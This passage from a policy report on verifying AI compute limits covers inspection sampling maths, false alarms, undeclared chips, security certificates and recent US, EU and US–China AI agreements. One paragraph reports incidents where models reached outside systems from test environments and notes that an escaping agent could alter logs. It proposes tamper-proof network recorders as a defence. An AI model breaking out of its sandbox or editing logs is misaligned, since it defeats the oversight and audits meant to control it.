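chance of missing all *k* ≈ (1 − *n*/10,000)<sup>*k*</sup>

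With ten altered chips and 2,600 inspections, this is 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 4.9%. The exact minimum is 2,588.

Both calculations assume that an inspector always recognises an altered chip. If an inspection detects an alteration only with probability *d*, an altered chip escapes unless the inspector both picks it and notices the change:

chance of missing all *k* ≈ (1 − *d* × *n*/10,000)<sup>*k*</sup>

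| Altered chips | Inspections needed if each always detects an alteration | If each detects 80% | If each detects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 | about 370 | about 590 |
| 10 | about 2,600 | about 3,200 | about 5,200 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, an inspector who examines every chip still has only an 80% or 50% chance of noticing the altered one. Inspecting the same chip again helps only if the misses are random. If the operator has used an alteration that the method can never reveal, such as the look-alike gates that defeated electron microscopy, *d* is zero and no sample is large enough. An inspectorate should therefore measure *d* for each kind of alteration it fears by hiding altered chips among good ones and testing whether its inspectors find them.

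How the inspector draws the sample also matters. Examining all eight accelerators in 37 servers covers 296 chips and is much quicker than opening the 265 or so servers that would contain a random sample of 294 chips. But if the operator put its 100 altered chips in just 13 servers, the inspector would have only about a 32% chance of opening one of them. At an hour per server, ten inspectors need about three and a half days for the random sample, which is reasonable for raising the chance of detection from 32% to 95%. To have the same chance of detecting just ten altered chips, they would need to open about 1,140 of the 1,250 servers, so they might as well inspect the whole site.

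Inspectors who check 294 chips would catch an operator with 100 altered chips 95% of the time, but an operator with five altered chips would pass about 86% of the time. Finding nothing in the 294 chips therefore doesn't make it 95% certain that the site is clean.

The relying party therefore has to decide how many altered chips would do real harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes a similar decision when it plans nuclear inspections around a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly enough to make a bomb. For a training limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the equivalent number of chips depends on how long they can run. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 accelerators would reach the limit in about 290 days, and 100 would take nearly eight years. A regulator that inspects every few months could reasonably set its significant quantity at 1,000 chips,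 for which 29 inspections are enough. If one stolen key could authenticate many machines, the significant quantity is one chip, and sampling is unsuitable. Accepting only the keys on file would remove that problem at lower cost than 9,500 inspections.

### Ten false alarms a day

Remote checks can cover every chip every day, but they produce false alarms. At the daily rate of 0.1% assumed earlier, the 10,000 accelerators would produce an average of ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. The probability of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000.

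Suppose the operator alters ten chips, and each then fails its check. The regulator sees about 20 alarms that day instead of the usual ten. Chance produces 20 or more about once every 290 days, so a single day with 20 alarms is suspicious but proves little. If the operator alters only one chip, about ten of the 11 alarms are false. Staff who have investigated hundreds of harmless alarms will probably expect the next one to be harmless.

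An immediate retest removes most of the false alarms if their causes are random. A chip with a 0.1% chance of failing each check will fail two in a row once in a million pairs of checks, or about once every 100 days across the whole site. The altered chips would fail both times. But many faults persist. A bad firmware update, for example, can make the same 300 chips fail all day, so they would fail the retest too.

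The regulator and operator therefore need to agree on a response before the first alarm. The rules for this data centre might look like this:

1. The verifier retests a failed chip within an hour, using a new nonce.
2. After a second failure, the operator takes the server out of service and leaves it closed.
3. The operator has three days to explain the failure, with the error logs and any record of a recent update.
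4. If the explanation doesn't account for the failure, an inspector opens the server within two weeks.
5. If more than 50 chips have unexplained failures at the end of a quarter, the regulator treats the whole declaration as unverified until inspectors have sampled the site again.

The figures are only examples, but each step has a purpose. The second keeps an operator from replacing an altered chip before anyone examines it. The last keeps an operator from disguising tampering as a series of unexplained faults, each too small to pursue. The three-day limit also protects an honest operator, because nobody can accuse it of tampering an hour after a software bug appears.

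The operator may also refuse to let the inspector in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, and that other parties could presume it hides a substantive one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The other parties could then respond without proving what was in the server. The presumption is fair only if the operator could have cooperated safely, which is one reason evidence must not expose secrets.

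For some methods, nobody can yet write such rules with confidence because the error rates are unknown. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly identifies other work as AI training, and he thinks regulators need those figures before they base decisions on the method. A manufacturer that offers a verification service should have to publish its false-alarm rate on a large group of chips in normal use. It should also publish how often the service misses deliberate tampering, as measured by an outside tester.

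### Chips that nobody declared

Valid answers prove that the declared chips exist, but they can't prove that the operator has no others, because an undeclared chip never receives a challenge. If an operator declares 10,000 accelerators and keeps another 2,000 undeclared in a warehouse, the regulator receives the same 10,000 valid answers as it would if the 2,000 didn't exist. Better cryptography can't reveal the extra chips, so the regulator has to compare the number that answered with a total from another source, such as the manufacturer's sales records.

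Those totals are incomplete for the world as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, use Epoch AI's estimates to show how incomplete:

| Frontier AI chips worldwide | Number |
|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.12 million |
| Held by other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown | 3.36 million |
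| Total | 20.2 million |

About 4.5 million chips, or 22%, can't be traced to a particular owner in this way. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough, and high, upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. A million accelerators at the speed assumed earlier would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about seven hours, if somebody could gather and connect them all in one place. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't show which building it is in.

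Large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s gives off about ten megawatts of heat, so it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100s, the site can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, it fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test data, the program found every site above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

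Electricity records are also less useful for checking small data centres than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. An investigator could visit every site above 10 megawatts, but hardly every site above 0.1 megawatts. Operators that generate their own electricity may not appear in the records at all.

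Whether small hidden sites matter depends on where the rule sets its limit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training above fixed limits, which range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A hidden site with 1,000 accelerators, which satellites would probably miss, would reach the lowest limit in about 29 days and the highest in about 79 years. To exceed the highest limit within a year, a state would have to hide roughly 100,000 accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding that many would be difficult, but they can't rule it out if the state tries hard to conceal the site. The problem gets harder as algorithms improve, because developers need less computation for the same abilities and a useful limit has to fall.

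Their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on one open-source analysis, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be better at detecting data centres. But states that cheat may also hide theirs better than the builders of ordinary data centres, who had no reason to disguise their chillers.

Undeclared hardware is best prevented before chips leave the supply chain. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. If an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory to a declared site, inspectors only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement began. Those older chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, so a hidden stock loses value each year. Until such tracking exists, a certificate for the declared data centre should state that it covers only the 10,000 chips at that address.

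### How much proof is enough?

Ansari gives the most detailed published answer to which evidence suits which relying party. He rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are and how well they suit four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a treaty with its own inspectorate, and self-regulation by companies. He based the ratings on his own reading of the literature and did not formally survey experts.

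For a domestic regulator, Ansari favours cloud companies' records, identity checks on their customers, software that recognises training, attestation by trusted execution environments, and licences for large training runs. He describes all of these as available now or soon, which is too optimistic for the example data centre. The operator has no cloud company to keep records about it or check its identity. Software has recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari also contradicts himself about workload attestation, which his feasibility table lists as needing more research. Both ratings are now partly right, because an operator can attest eight GPUs in one server but not a training run across 1,250 servers.

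He rates physical inspection as deployable today but doesn't include it among the best tools for a domestic regulator. Inspection is easier for a domestic regulator than for anyone else, because a law can give its staff the right to enter the building. The companies it regulates also have to worry about fines, whistleblowers and prosecution. The regulator can reasonably accept the manufacturer's certificates and reference values, require attestation from every chip, and send inspectors to examine a few dozen chips each quarter. It can catch a company that reports 25 days of training instead of 30 without ruling out a Trojan in the silicon.

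An export licensor has a simpler question to answer, whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be, and is in a stronger position to answer it. Ansari recommends location checks and remote attestation for this purpose, alongside the export controls themselves. This part of his mapping has held up best, since NVIDIA already requires some foreign customers to run location software. The licensor can check every chip instead of a sample, and can put the burden on the exporter by holding back the next shipment until 99% of the last one is confirmed to be in the right place. In a shipment of 10,000 chips, that could still leave 100 unaccounted for. If each costs $30,000, those chips are worth $3 million, which is enough to attract a smuggler, though 100 chips are far too few for a leading training run. Unlike a prosecutor, the licensor doesn't have to prove who is at fault before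 it delays a shipment.

A rival state needs much more, because it can't rely on the operator, a manufacturer in the other country or certificates from either. For a treaty, Ansari prefers on-chip counters, cryptographic proofs of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, supply-chain controls and inspection. Most of these are still years from widespread use. His list leaves out the network recorders described in the previous section, which may be quicker to deploy because they don't require new accelerators. States may therefore be able to verify some things before better chips arrive.

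The rival state can also accept a lower chance of detection in each inspection if inspections are frequent. If each inspection has a 50% chance of finding a violation, independent quarterly inspections have a 94% chance of finding a lasting one within a year. That may deter a government that would suffer badly from exposure. But if a violation takes only a month, such as training a single model on 10,000 accelerators, the evidence may be gone before the second visit. To catch such violations, the state needs continuous records or an inspection that is very likely to succeed the first time.

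Ansari warns governments against passing laws that assume immature mechanisms already work, because unenforceable rules damage the regulator's credibility. A law can avoid this by setting fixed requirements and letting the accepted evidence change. For example, it could require a complete count of accelerators, accepting an inspector's count now and an automatic one once someone has shown that it works.

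### What existing certificates cover

A regulator might try to save work by requiring products with a recognised security certificate. Three certification schemes are relevant, and each covers a different part of the problem.

FIPS 140-3 is the current US government standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that store keys and carry out encryption or signing. An accredited laboratory tests the module's algorithms, key handling and self-tests, and the US and Canadian governments issue the certificate. The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires almost no physical protection. Level 2 requires features that reveal tampering, such as seals or a coating, and level 4 requires an enclosure that detects an intrusion from any direction and erases the keys. A claim that an accelerator "has FIPS 140-3" is therefore of little use unless it states the level. The certificate also covers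 only what lies inside a boundary the manufacturer draws, which may be one small block on the chip. Within that boundary, it covers only the listed hardware and firmware versions. The rest of the accelerator could run altered code and the certificate would still be accurate.

Common Criteria, an international standard, can cover a whole product. The manufacturer or another sponsor writes a document called a security target, which states what the product protects, against which attackers and under which assumptions. A laboratory then checks the product against that document. The assurance levels, from 1 to 7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory checked, not how secure the product is. A processor could reach a fairly high level even if its security target assumes that nobody will attach equipment to the server's memory. For the data centre with 10,000 accelerators, that assumption excludes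 the attacker the regulator fears most. The regulator therefore has to read the security target, especially its assumptions about physical access. More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, at least for the lower levels, but China isn't among them, so the scheme would be an awkward basis for an agreement between the United States and China.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre equipment, runs the scheme that fits most closely with attestation. In its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, an approved outside company reviews the source code of a device's firmware and issues a short signed report. The report contains the hash of the reviewed version and lists the remaining weaknesses. A verifier that receives this hash from an accelerator can look up the report and learn that an outsider has reviewed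 the code. This partly answers the objection that a hash identifies firmware without showing that it is safe. But the device's manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, every new version needs another review, and a firmware review doesn't cover the circuits the firmware runs on.

All three schemes examine a product, usually through a few samples. None shows whether the 10,000 chips in a particular building match those samples, whether the operator has declared them all, or what they computed last month. Certificates can support the claim that the evidence is authentic, and a firmware review can reduce dependence on the manufacturer's word, but the regulator has to get the remaining evidence from the site. A useful new scheme would certify the data centre itself, including its seals, entrances, repair records and response to alarms, and withdraw the certificate if any of these no longer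 met the standard.

### What current rules ask for

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Providers must document the computing resources and time they used for training. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand this documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who can get access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A provider that gives false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

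These provisions don't require attestation, sealed servers or data centre inspections, but they don't forbid the Commission from using hardware evidence. It could probably ask for attestation reports or workload certificates under Article 91 if the provider already had them. Article 92 is a weaker basis for examining chips, because it concerns access to the model. These powers are also directed at the model's provider, which may have trained it on someone else's machines in another country. The simplest improvement would be for the Commission to say which hardware evidence it would accept in support of a reported training figure, so that companies have a reason to start producing it.

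The main new instrument in the United States is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify one way of testing, so two companies could satisfy it with very different evidence.

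The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date. None of these commitments mentions chips, firmware or data centres, even though the largest maker of AI accelerators signed the accord.

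Hardware evidence could still help verify one of the promises, the signatories' commitment to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). In several recent incidents, models reached outside systems from test environments. A company's own logs are weak evidence of such breakouts, since an AI agent that breaks out may be able to alter them. A separate network recorder at the edge of the test environment would give the auditor a record that neither the model nor the company's ordinary software could edit. The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards, so they could require such recorders without waiting for Congress.

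A federal task force might also take up hardware verification. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the administration's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The firm describes the government's approach as light regulation, so a demand for hardware proof would be surprising.

The United States and China have begun talks on AI but have not started verification. In September 2026, they included a dialogue on AI in their trade consultations for the first time, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). They then agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice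 for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The incident channel depends on each government's honesty and on its knowledge of its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make large AI companies report incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He expects the channel would also need technical staff. These staff could later handle disputed evidence from chips, which would require similar skills and a similar threshold for raising an alarm. So far, the channel is for sharing warnings, and neither side has offered the other a way to check them.

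The Shenzhen summit produced a firmer promise. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Chip attestation can't verify this. It might show that a military computer had loaded software with a button for human approval, but not that an officer had thought before pressing it. In any case, governments are unlikely to let a rival attest their command systems.

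Hardware evidence would be much better suited to verifying a limit on training or an inventory of data centres, but the US government has ruled out anything of that kind for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

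Governments will therefore probably first rely heavily on evidence from chips in export licensing. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department will have to decide which proof of location or inventory it accepts, how many unresponsive chips it tolerates and what an exporter must do about them.
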